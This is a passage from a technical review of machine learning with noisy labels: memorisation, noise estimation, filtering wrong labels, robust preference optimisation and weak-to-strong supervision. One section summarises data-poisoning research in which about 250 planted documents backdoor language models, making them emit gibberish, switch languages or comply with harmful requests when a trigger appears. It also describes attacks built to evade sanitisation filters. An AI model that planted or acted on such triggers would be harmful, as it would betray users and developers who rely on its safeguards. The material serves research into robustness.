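They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training pictures in these pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 affected test pictures it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. Part of the benefit of keeping these training pictures comes from how people collected the data, because CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates and photographs from the same series. Almost all effects above 40 points involved such pictures. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs were similar pictures from different series.

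About 18,100 of CIFAR-100's training pictures passed the 0.25 threshold for memorisation, but at least 17,000 of them did not noticeably help with any single test picture. Some of these were mislabelled, and others were correctly labelled pictures of things that the test set does not contain.

Feldman also disputes the conclusion, drawn from experiments by Arpit and colleagues, that a network can do without memorisation. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout and similar methods reduce a network's fit to random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones. But on the real labels, nearly all of their regularised networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly while reaching at most 78% accuracy on test pictures, so they had memorised many real labels too.

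### Recovering the noise from the labels

If the mistakes follow a known pattern, a learner can correct for them. Under class-dependent noise, methods given the table of mistake rates can approach the best classifier from noisy labels alone. Estimating the table requires an extra assumption, usually that the data contain anchor points, which are inputs that certainly belong to one class. For example, among pictures that are certainly tigers, the share labelled "cheetah" is the table's entry for that mistake.

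Input-dependent noise is much harder. As *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) puts it, a problem with K classes then has K² unknown functions of the input in place of K² unknown constants. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give a two-class example in which no amount of data would be enough:

| | Chance that the true label is + | Chance that a true + becomes − | Chance that a true − becomes + | Share of + labels |
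|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear input, careless labelling | 100% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Ambiguous input, more careful labelling | 70% | 10% | 23.3% | 70% |

Someone who sees one label per input can learn at most the last column, which is the same in both rows. They therefore can't tell from the labels whether the true answer for this kind of input is certain or doubtful.

Several independent labels for the same input contain the missing information. Three labels would all be + in 34% of cases in the first row and 51% in the second. Liu, Cheng and Zhang prove that three independent labels per input are necessary and sufficient in general. With two classes, three labels are needed because there are three unknowns, the rates in the table. One label per input gives one number, the share of +. Two labels give two, since the chances of zero, one and two + labels must add up to one, and three labels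 likewise give three.

The result recovers the rates only up to a swap of the class names. An input that is truly + and gets the wrong label 80% of the time has the same distribution of labels as one that is truly − and gets the wrong label 20% of the time, so even unlimited relabelling cannot reveal a mistake that most labellers make.

Other methods replace the extra labels with assumptions about similar inputs. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) compares each example's label with those of its two nearest neighbours, which in effect gives the example three labels if all three share a true class. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022), by Cheng, Liu and colleagues, assumes that nearby inputs have similar rates of mislabelling. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent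 Label Noise* (2024) proves that the noise is recoverable if the learner can isolate the part of the input that causes it, such as the blur in an X-ray. Neighbours help least with the pictures in Feldman's argument, which have no close neighbours.

### When ignoring the noise is close to optimal

Learning can succeed even when the noise cannot be recovered, because a classifier only has to rank the right class first, and wrong labels often leave the ranking intact. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) measure how much of the ranking survives using relative signal strength. For each input, they take the top class's lead over each other class under the noisy labels, divide it by the same lead under the true labels, and keep the smallest ratio.

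If a picture certainly shows a chicken and "dog" is the only other class, 20% wrong labels reduce the lead of "chicken" over "dog" from 1 to 0.6, so the signal strength is 0.6. With 40% wrong labels it is 0.2, and if most of the labels are wrong it is zero.

Let ε be the share of inputs whose signal strength is no higher than some level κ, and let n be the number of examples. Zhu and colleagues proved two results:

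- For any learning method, there is a problem of this kind on which its error exceeds the best possible by at least ε(K − 1)/K, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/(κ√n).
- A learner that picks the classifier with the fewest mismatches on the noisy labels, as if they were all correct, exceeds the best possible error by at most ε, plus a term of similar form that also depends on how flexible the classifier is.

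With ten classes and ε = 4%, the unavoidable part is 3.6%, compared with at most 4% for the learner that ignores the noise, so no method can do much better in the worst case. The second term depends on κ√n, so inputs with a signal strength of 0.2 need about nine times as many examples as inputs with a strength of 0.6.

The upper limit assumes that the family of classifiers includes the best one for the noisy labels, and that the family is small compared with the amount of data. A deep network trained from scratch breaks the second condition, since it can fit every wrong label. Zhu and colleagues therefore take a network trained without labels to represent images, freeze it, and train only a linear classifier on its output, using the noisy labels as they are.

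| Data | Share of wrong labels | Frozen features, noise ignored | Best of four specialised methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | about 9% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | about 40% | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100N | about 40% | 83.2% | 73.8% |

The classifier was ordinary logistic regression, so its update function was monotone. Hu and Ma's best redescending loss reached 81.8% and 59.8% on the last two datasets. The gap between the two methods reflects the features more than the update rule, because the frozen network, DINOv2, was trained on far more images than CIFAR contains. The result still shows that a monotone rule can tolerate 40% human labelling errors when the trainable part of the model is too simple to memorise them. A linear classifier can also fail if a few inputs lie far from the rest, as in Long and Servedio's four-point example.

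Zhu and colleagues also estimated that the noisy labels for CIFAR-10N favour the wrong class for no more than 4% of pictures, although 40% of the labels in the dataset's "worst" set are wrong. For the other mislabelled ones, the correct label is more common among similar pictures.

### Finding the wrong labels

Detection methods are meant to remove wrong labels before they do harm. Most rely on the early phase of training, before the network memorises the mistakes.

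The simplest method warms up with cross-entropy, then applies a hard cut-off on the error, training only on the examples with the smallest losses. A network that selects its own training examples can reinforce its own mistakes, so *Co-teaching* (2018) trains two networks, each selecting examples for the other. An older method, Decoupling, also uses two networks but updates them only on examples where their predictions differ. On MNIST, with 45% of each digit's labels changed to one other digit, ordinary training reached 56.5% accuracy, Decoupling 58.0% and Co-teaching 87.6%. Disagreement probably helps so little because it picks out difficult examples, and wrong labels are at least as common among those as elsewhere.

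Northcutt and colleagues flagged doubtful test labels using confident learning, which sets a threshold for each class equal to the average probability the model gives that class on examples labelled with it. The method flags an example as a likely mistake if the model's probability for some other class exceeds that class's threshold. Crowd workers confirmed only about half of the flagged labels as wrong, so a learner that deleted every flagged example would lose roughly one correctly labelled example for each mislabelled one it removed.

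*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a hard example and a mislabelled one have the same loss, so a cut-off cannot separate them. Suppose that after 30 passes through the data, a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.20 for two pictures, both labelled "dog", so each has a loss of 1.6.

| | "dog", start → pass 30 | "cat", start → pass 30 | Lead of "dog" over "cat" |
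|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual dog | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.10 → 0.15 | rises from 0 to 0.05 |
| A cat labelled "dog" | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.10 → 0.24 | falls from 0 to −0.04 |

An update function would treat the two pictures alike. Confidence tracking records how far the supplied label leads every other class after each pass, and accepts the label if all the leads tend to rise. It checks this with the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of passes and counts how often the later value is higher. Thirty passes make 435 pairs, and at the 1% significance level that Pan and colleagues use, a lead must be higher at the later pass in about 65% of them.

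Pan and colleagues added the examples that confidence tracking accepts to those selected by each of four existing methods. "Small loss" fits two bell curves to the losses and keeps the examples under the curve with the lower average loss. "Average margin" keeps examples whose margin, averaged over training, is large. "Features" keeps examples whose internal representation resembles that of their class. "Own threshold" evaluates each example against the network's past confidence on it. The table gives results on CIFAR-100. Precision is the share of selected labels that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct labels that are selected.

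| Method | 40% class-dependent flips: precision / recall | 40% crowd mistakes: precision / recall | Correct labels discarded per 1,000, crowd mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss | 98.6 / 63.8 | 89.5 / 72.8 | 272 |
| Small loss + tracking | 96.5 / 82.1 | 87.0 / 84.6 | 154 |
| Average margin | 86.3 / 72.0 | 84.5 / 84.7 | 153 |
| Average margin + tracking | 88.8 / 76.7 | 84.6 / 85.7 | 143 |
| Features | 70.0 / 72.1 | 73.2 / 83.7 | 163 |
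| Features + tracking | 72.8 / 85.9 | 73.0 / 94.0 | 60 |
| Own threshold | 96.9 / 73.9 | 85.8 / 79.1 | 209 |
| Own threshold + tracking | 96.6 / 87.6 | 85.9 / 86.3 | 137 |

The last column counts all discarded correct labels, easy and hard. The small-loss method discards examples with a high loss, so the correct labels it discards are hard almost by definition. It discards more than a quarter of the correct labels in the crowd data, more than a third under class-dependent flips, and 29% even with 20% random flips, the easiest case.

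Confidence tracking recovers some of the examples that the small-loss method rejects. Per 1,000 training examples with class-dependent flips, it recovers about 110 correct labels and 13 wrong ones. With crowd mistakes, it recovers about 71 correct labels and 24 wrong ones. About a quarter of the labels it recovers in that case are wrong because networks also learn systematic mistakes early in training.

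The gains in test accuracy are modest. For the small-loss method on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 68.8% under class-dependent flips and from 60.2% to 62.7% with crowd workers' labelling mistakes. On photographs from the web, Pan and colleagues added tracking to four stronger methods that also use the rejected pictures, and accuracy on the WebVision test set rose by 0 to 0.7 points.

### Labels planted by an attacker

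All of these methods assume that wrong labels are accidents. Someone who plants them on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning, can choose ones that pass the filter. In the example of the repeated chicken picture, suppose the model gives "chicken" a probability of 0.8 and a rule drops every label with an error above 0.9. A planted "dog" label has an error of 0.8, so the rule keeps it. If the attacker plants enough of them to raise the share of "dog" labels from 20% to 60%, training with cross-entropy lowers the probability of "chicken" to 0.4. The error of the planted labels shrinks as this happens, so the rule never drops them.

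Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, built attacks on filters that look for unusual training examples, including filters based on the loss and on distance to neighbouring examples. They placed the poisoned examples close together, so that each one's neighbours made it look normal, and used constrained optimisation to choose examples that would pass the filters. With 3% poisoned data they raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%. Earlier attacks that did not account for the filters failed against them.

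Language models are an obvious target for poisoning because developers train them on text from the public web. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one), so its labels come from the text itself, and anyone who can publish a web page can supply some. Until recently, researchers measured such attacks by the percentage of the data the attacker controls, which suggested that larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data.

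For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

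The example of the repeated picture suggests why the percentage of poisoned documents matters so little. The trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so they are the majority for that input however much other text there is. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

A rule that discounts large errors might weaken this attack, because no model can predict random tokens, so their errors stay close to 1. It would be less effective against an attack in ordinary language. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German after a trigger, and a German sentence is fairly predictable once it has begun. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,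 which refuses harmful requests, to comply with them when a trigger was present. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German attack, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

Two papers from 2026 study attacks without a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) plants comments that favour one of two rival names in public discussions, and measures how often the model then prefers that name. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference from 55.3% to 73.9%, and poisoning 0.001% raised it to 58.3%. Before fine-tuning, the effect was roughly the same in larger models, but instruction fine-tuning removed more of it from them. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. These models are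 tiny by current standards, and the experiment fixed the share of poisoned tokens, so it does not test whether a constant number of comments would be enough.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the damage to a model's general ability to predict clean text grows as a power of the poisoned share of the training data. The exponent is not a whole number, and it changes with model size and training time.

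### Limiting the influence of each example

If nobody can identify the bad examples, another defence is to limit how much any example can influence training. Halder and colleagues calculate how much information this limit loses when the clean data have a heavy tail, so that some of the information is in rare examples with very large values. Suppose training caps every example's contribution at τ. Raising τ loses less of the clean information but gives each poisoned example more influence.

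In the simplest version, the chance that a clean value exceeds u falls as 1/u^q. The ceiling then distorts the clean average by about 1/τ^(q−1), while a poisoned share ε moves it by about ετ. With q = 2 and 1% poison, the two compare as follows, leaving out constant factors:

| Ceiling τ | Distortion from cutting clean values | Shift from poison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
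| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The best ceiling is 10, which leaves a shift of 0.20. The harm to the model grows with the square of the shift. Repeating the calculation for other values of ε shows that the harm at the best ceiling is proportional to ε, so a tenth of the poison does a tenth of the harm. In a smooth problem without heavy tails, which needs no ceiling, it would do a hundredth. Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent of ε is 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful compared with the number of parameters, and q/(q + 2) when the two grow in proportion. For q = 2, the second exponent is one half, so a tenth of the poison still does about a third of the harm.

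Differential privacy, the strictest limit in common use, bounds the effect of any one training example on the finished model. A ceiling on U(e) alone is weaker, since an attacker can still choose inputs with high leverage. Under the basic form of differential privacy with the privacy parameter set to 1, adding or changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7. The bound compounds with the number of examples, so for 250 poisoned documents it is about 2.7 to the power of 250, which is too large to give any protection.

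Differential privacy also prevents the memorisation that Feldman argues is needed. Feldman cites a comparison in which private training reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without privacy. The private models' errors were mostly on outliers or unusual members of a class. In other experiments, accuracy fell furthest for the groups with the fewest examples.

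## Language models trained on preferences and on a weaker model's labels

A language model trained only to predict text does not reliably give helpful answers. Developers therefore train it further on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked the better one. A wrong mark is a wrong label in a two-class problem, so the dispute over large errors applies here too. The most widely used update rule for these pairs is monotone, and several groups have proposed replacements.

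### The update rule for a marked pair

The usual model of such judgements, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every answer a score called its reward. The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))). Developers can fit a separate reward model to the marks and then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter method, DPO, which needs no separate reward model. It defines an answer's reward by how much more probable the answer has become since an earlier, fixed version of the model, called the reference model:

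r = β × (log-probability now − log-probability under the reference model)

Let g be the reward of the marked answer minus the reward of the other, and let p = 1/(1 + exp(−g)). The DPO loss is −log p, which is two-class cross-entropy with margin g, so it pushes g up with strength equal to the prediction error, e = 1 − p. Training raises the log-probability of the marked answer and lowers that of the other, each with strength βe, where β is a positive constant. The update function of DPO is therefore U(e) = e.

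Suppose a pair consists of a correct answer and a wrong one, and β is 0.1. Training on other pairs has raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 12 and lowered that of the wrong answer by 10. If the annotator chose the correct answer, g = 0.1 × 22 = 2.2, p = 0.90 and e = 0.10. If the annotator chose the wrong one by mistake, g = −2.2 and e = 0.90, so the update is nine times as large as it would be with the right label.

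At the start of training the model and the reference model are identical, so g = 0 and e = 0.5 for every pair, even if the model already encodes which answer is correct. All marks therefore have equal weight at first, and the errors begin to differ only as the model learns what the marks have in common. Starting at 0.5 also avoids the problem that redescending rules have with a thousand classes, where every example starts with an error close to 1.

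*Direct Preference Optimization* reports that training without the weight e, so that every pair counts equally, can make the model's output degenerate.

### How many marks are wrong, and what they cost

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published estimates and puts the share of wrong preference labels at 20–40%. Estimates for crowd workers on one set of questions ranged from 19% to 37%. Labels from language models and reward models were no more accurate, with estimates from 15% to 41% depending on the dataset. A label counts as wrong if it disagrees with a trusted judgement, such as an expert's, so the figures include some honest differences of opinion.

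Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model's labels as correct, corrupted them at chosen rates and trained a smaller language model on them with DPO. They measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model's answers beat those it gave before preference training. Below 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45% noise, preference training improved the model on balance.

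Gao and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for memorisation. Holding the model closer to the reference model did not help, and more dropout made the results worse. Filtering out pairs with low confidence helped against some kinds of noise. They also compared random flips with two kinds of noise that mostly affect pairs whose responses are close in quality. All three did about the same harm at the same noise rate, though none of them had a consistent bias.

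Im and Li (2025) explain the shape of this curve in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* In their model, the internal representations of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, one for each preferred answer, and a fixed share ε of the marks is flipped at random. They limit the number of training steps, as developers usually do. If the clusters are compact and far apart, the error on new pairs stays close to zero until ε is near one half. The number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so 40% noise requires about 16 times as many as 10%. If the clusters are less separated, accuracy starts to fall earlier, and near ε = 0.5 it falls in a straight line.

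The theorem covers DPO and several other losses because, during these early steps, each loss weights all pairs about equally. The choice of update function matters only later. When Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of questions about a model's own dispositions, accuracy held up longer on the set whose two clusters were farther apart. They tested the model on ranking given answers, which is easier than writing good ones.

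### A redescending rule for preferences

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, argue that a bounded push is not enough. Their test of true robustness is the redescending property from robust statistics: as the model's disagreement with a flipped mark grows without limit, the influence of that mark must go to zero. They prove that DPO fails, since its push approaches a constant, and they list four variants that fail as well:

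- IPO uses a squared loss, so its push has no upper limit.
- cDPO assumes that a share c of the marks is wrong and subtracts c from every push.
- rDPO makes the same assumption and adds c/(1 − 2c) to every push.
- Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model already fits.

The entry for Dr. DPO is doubtful. Fujisawa and colleagues give its loss as −β′ times the logarithm of the average of p^(1/β′) over the data. Differentiating this gives each pair an update proportional to e(1 − e)^(1/β′), which falls to zero as e approaches 1. This is the same update function as that of generalised cross-entropy, a redescending loss.

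The case of rDPO shows that a rule can correct for random flips without redescending. If the clean marks would push with strength e, and a share c of them is flipped, the average push under rDPO is

(1 − c)[e + c/(1 − 2c)] − c[(1 − e) + c/(1 − 2c)] = e

If preference labels are flipped at random, a user who knows the flip rate c can cancel the effect of the flips exactly, but only on average over many pairs. A large network can still memorise each flipped pair.

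Fujisawa and colleagues propose Hölder-DPO, which replaces −log p with

−(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ)

Multiplying the slope of this loss by p(1 − p) gives the update function U(e) = γ(1 + γ) e²(1 − e)^γ. With the default γ = 2, it is symmetric about its peak at e = 0.5. In the worked example, the correct label and the mistaken one would each produce an update of size 0.049, compared with 0.375 at the peak.

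With γ = 2, the rule only just meets the condition for avoiding lock-in on a repeated input, and with a larger γ it fails. If γ is 6 and 40% of the marks are flipped, a repeated pair moves further toward the wrong answer once the correct answer's probability drops below about 0.475. Starting every pair at 0.5 reduces this danger, but 0.5 is only slightly above that threshold.

### Estimating the share of wrong marks

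Hölder-DPO also produces an estimate of how many marks are wrong. If the rule ignores the flipped pairs, it fits a model to the clean share of the data alone, and the size of that share can be worked out from the fitted probabilities. The estimate simplifies to

1 − (average of p) × (average of p^γ) / (average of p^(γ+1))

Suppose 20% of the marks are wrong, and the model gives right marks a probability of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.05. With γ = 2 the estimate is 19%. If the model is less sure and gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the estimate drops to 9%. The estimate can also be too high, because it partly measures how much the pairs differ in difficulty. If every mark is right but half the pairs are close calls, so that the model gives half the marks 0.95 and the other half 0.55, the estimate is 12%.

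On film reviews with 10% to 40% of preference pairs artificially flipped, Hölder-DPO had a higher average reward than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO. Its estimate of the flipped share was accurate up to 20% and then levelled off. At 40% flips, the default γ gave an estimate of 24%, and 93% of the flagged pairs were truly flipped. Raising γ to 6 brought the estimate to 41%, but the proportion of flagged pairs that were truly flipped fell to 83%. On a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% flips, a 12-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 64.7% with Hölder-DPO, against 60.2% with DPO.

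Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, a widely used set of human preferences, without flipping any labels themselves. It estimated that about 25% of the preference labels were wrong. Removing the flagged pairs improved every training method, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. Many of the flagged pairs came from prompts that a model should refuse, where both answers gave the harmful information. Removing those pairs is sensible because neither answer is good, but their labels aren't wrong in the way a misclick is.

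### What the proof assumes

The estimate depends on the assumption that the model can represent the true preferences exactly and that it would then give flipped pairs a probability close to zero. The second part fails for close calls. If judges prefer one answer 60% of the time, a flipped mark has a probability of 0.4, and its error doesn't show that it was flipped. The experiments mostly avoided close calls. The film-review experiment used only pairs with a clear difference in reward, and in one dialogue dataset GPT-4 had rewritten the preferred answers that were poor.

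Correct labels can also have a very low probability. Suppose most pairs in a dataset favour the longer answer, and the model has learned to favour length. A rare pair in which the short answer is better might then get p = 0.05. DPO's update on this pair has 95% of its maximum strength, and Hölder-DPO's has under 4%. The pair is a hard example like those in earlier sections, and nothing in the proof prevents it from being down-weighted. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of robustness treats the majority opinion as the truth and minority opinions as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic text, but inappropriate where people legitimately disagree.

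Errors that follow a pattern are harder still to handle. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped preference labels according to answer length, so that the data favoured shorter answers. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO. A redescending update function would explain this, since a model that has learned the bias has large errors on the correct labels that contradict it, and the function then discounts those labels. The paper's own method shrinks the updates from pairs whose margin a small change to the model could reverse. Its performance declined smoothly as the flip rate rose and stayed ahead.

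### Sparse outliers and inferred reliability

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong marks as rare outliers. Their method, R3M, gives each pair its own correction δ, which it adds to the margin g, and charges a penalty of λ for each unit of correction. Most corrections are then zero. A positive one appears only when the error is above λ, and it is just large enough to bring the error back down to λ. The resulting update function is

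U(e) = the smaller of e and λ

This is Huber's rule applied to preferences, monotone and capped.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned rewards converge on the true ones if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the number of pairs. A constant 20% rate of wrong labels does not meet this condition. For the error in the rewards to shrink as fast as it does with clean data, there must also be no more wrong labels than possible combinations of prompt and answer. The theorem uses a penalty of 1/n on a loss averaged over n pairs, which is equivalent to capping the error on each pair at 1. No pair's error exceeds 1, so at that setting every correction is zero and R3M is the same as ordinary training. The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer the cap to ordinary training.

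The experiments are better evidence. In simulated robot control, R3M beat cross-entropy in 26 of 27 settings. When the labels flipped were those of the clearest 25% of pairs, both methods failed, reaching at most 26% of the return from training on the true reward. With Llama-2 7B, R3M raised the win rate against the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. Each rate comes from 800 prompts, so its margin of error is about 3.4 points either way. R3M gave a positive correction to only 1.2% of the dialogue pairs, while Hölder-DPO found 25% of the labels wrong in the same Anthropic data, so neither figure strictly measures the noise.

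RE-PO, from Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, infers how likely each mark is to be correct. Every annotator has a reliability η, the probability that one of their marks is right. The method alternates between two steps. It computes the probability that a mark is correct, given the model and the annotator:

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

Then it trains the model towards w instead of towards certainty, and resets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their marks. Applied to DPO, this gives a push of w − p, or

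U(e) = (2η − 1) e(1 − e) / [η(1 − e) + (1 − η)e]

For a single annotator, the formula is the rule from the Edinburgh course note on labels that may come from a coin toss, with η = 0.9 corresponding to a 20% chance of a toss. Under this formula, the push from a very implausible mark shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative unless the annotator's reliability has fallen below one half, in which case all of the annotator's marks count in reverse. Cao and colleagues write instead that a very implausible mark reverses the direction of training. *PLC-DPO* (2026) goes further by sorting individual pairs into clean, flipped and tied, then reinforcing, reversing or neutralising them.

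The table compares the push on a pair's margin under these rules. In the worked example, the correct mark is in the column for 0.1 and the mistaken one is in the column for 0.9.

| Rule | e = 0.1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.9 | e = 0.99 | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | yes |
| cDPO, c = 0.2 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.79 | yes |
| rDPO, c = 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 1.32 | yes |
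| R3M, λ = 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes |
| RE-PO, η = 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.07 | no |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.001 | no |

Cao and colleagues tested four of these rules on preference data without added flips. The next table gives the rules' win rates in per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model to compare answers and corrects for their length.

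| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.1 | 29.7 |
| DPO | 28.5 | 40.8 |
| rDPO | 28.1 | 37.3 |
| Hölder-DPO | 30.1 | 39.3 |
| RE-PO applied to DPO | 35.5 | 44.1 |

Hölder-DPO has a clear advantage under artificial flips, but here it makes a small gain on one model and a small loss on the other. RE-PO does best, but its lead over DPO on Mistral depends on the starting reliability. The lead was 7.0 points with a starting reliability of 0.9, and between 2.4 and 2.9 points with 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55. On a dataset with 227 identified annotators, RE-PO beat DPO by 3.0 points on Mistral and 4.4 on Llama.

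Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO's estimates of annotators' reliability converge to the true values if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. They note that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels, and the method would then fail to clean the data. Knowing who gave each label helps because an annotator's many other labels are evidence about a doubtful one. An update function that depends only on the error cannot use that evidence.

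### Labels from a weaker model

People may one day have to supervise models that are more capable than they are. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of this problem that can be tested now. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the large model on correct labels and called its performance the strong ceiling.

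The measure of success is the performance gap recovered. If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 84%, the student has recovered 24 of the 30 points, or 80%. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, ordinary training recovered a median of about 25% of the gap on language tasks. The student did better than its supervisor but copied many of the supervisor's mistakes.

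Burns and colleagues then added an auxiliary confidence loss. As *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) gives the formula, it is

loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy with the weak label + α × cross-entropy with the student's own answer

The student's own answer is its current prediction, rounded to a single class. The weight α starts at zero and rises during training, so the student learns from the weak labels before its own answers have any influence.

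With two classes and a rounding threshold of one half, the push towards the weak label is e, as before, if the student agrees with that label, because both terms push the same way. If the student disagrees, the push is (1 − α)e − α(1 − e) = e − α. The update function rises until e = 0.5, drops by α and then rises again, so it is not monotone. With α = 0.75 and e = 0.6, the push is −0.15, which is away from the weak label. Training on this example alone then settles at e = 0.75, where the student still gives its own answer a probability of 0.75.

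If α is below one half, e − α is positive for every disagreement, so training eventually moves the student to the weak label. This may be why *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight gain from the confidence loss in tests on GPT-2 models, where α was 0.2. In the same tests, reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the student's and the supervisor's probabilities, consistently beat the standard loss. Its push is e(1 − e) times the supervisor's log-odds for its label, so it redescends and is smaller for labels the supervisor gave with low confidence.

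In the original experiments, the confidence loss raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. A version of GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. Burns and colleagues found that the student copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, but that in some settings the loss made little difference or did harm. The research group EleutherAI repeated the tests on 21 language datasets with Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. Most of the training changes it tried did not help, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit.

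### When the student should keep its own answer

Keeping the student's answer helps if the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of two-choice questions and the student, on its own, on 90%, with independent mistakes. Out of 100 questions, only the student is right on 27 and only the supervisor on 7. If the student is right on only 60%, those numbers become 18 and 28, and the confidence loss preserves more mistakes than it prevents. The loss depends on the student's starting belief in the same way as lock-in does.

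The student's beliefs also do not stay independent of the supervisor's for long. By the time α has risen, the student may already have learned the supervisor's systematic errors from the weak labels, and the confidence loss would then reinforce them. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) summarises a theory that a student corrects a wrong label if enough similar examples are labelled correctly. Scattered mistakes meet this condition, but consistent ones do not, because the similar examples are mislabelled too.

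Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed one kind of consistent mistake. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak supervisor may use the background to identify the animal. The minority examples are those with the unusual background. In their theory, with enough weak labels, the student always outperforms its supervisor if minority examples are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data the supervisor labels. If the shares differ, the advantage shrinks with the square of the difference. With 40% in one and 10% in the other, the student can do worse than its supervisor, however many weak labels it gets.

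As a remedy, Liu, Dong and Lei retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, using generalised cross-entropy, a redescending loss. On four image datasets, this improved average accuracy for 67 of 70 combinations of models and settings. Selecting the examples added 2.7 to 5.1 points, and replacing ordinary cross-entropy added 0.5 to 3.5 points. Part of the benefit came from discarding minority images, which helps when the supervisor learned from skewed data because its labels for those images are the least reliable.

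When the labels are correct, the same loss can instead make a model rely even more on the background. Liu, Dong and Lei cite earlier work in which this happened with generalised cross-entropy and the same kind of skew. The cows in deserts were rare, so they had large errors, and the loss reduced their influence. *Trust Functions* (2026) accordingly treats choosing which weak labels to trust as the central problem, and notes that confidently wrong labels can destabilise the student's learning when the new data differ from the data the supervisor learned from.

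## Reinforcement learning with wrong answer keys

With preference pairs and weak labels, a language model learns from judgements that someone else has already made. For mathematics and programming, developers often have the model write its own answers instead and reward those that match a key. A wrong key has no effect until the model writes an answer that matches it.

### How a reward becomes an update

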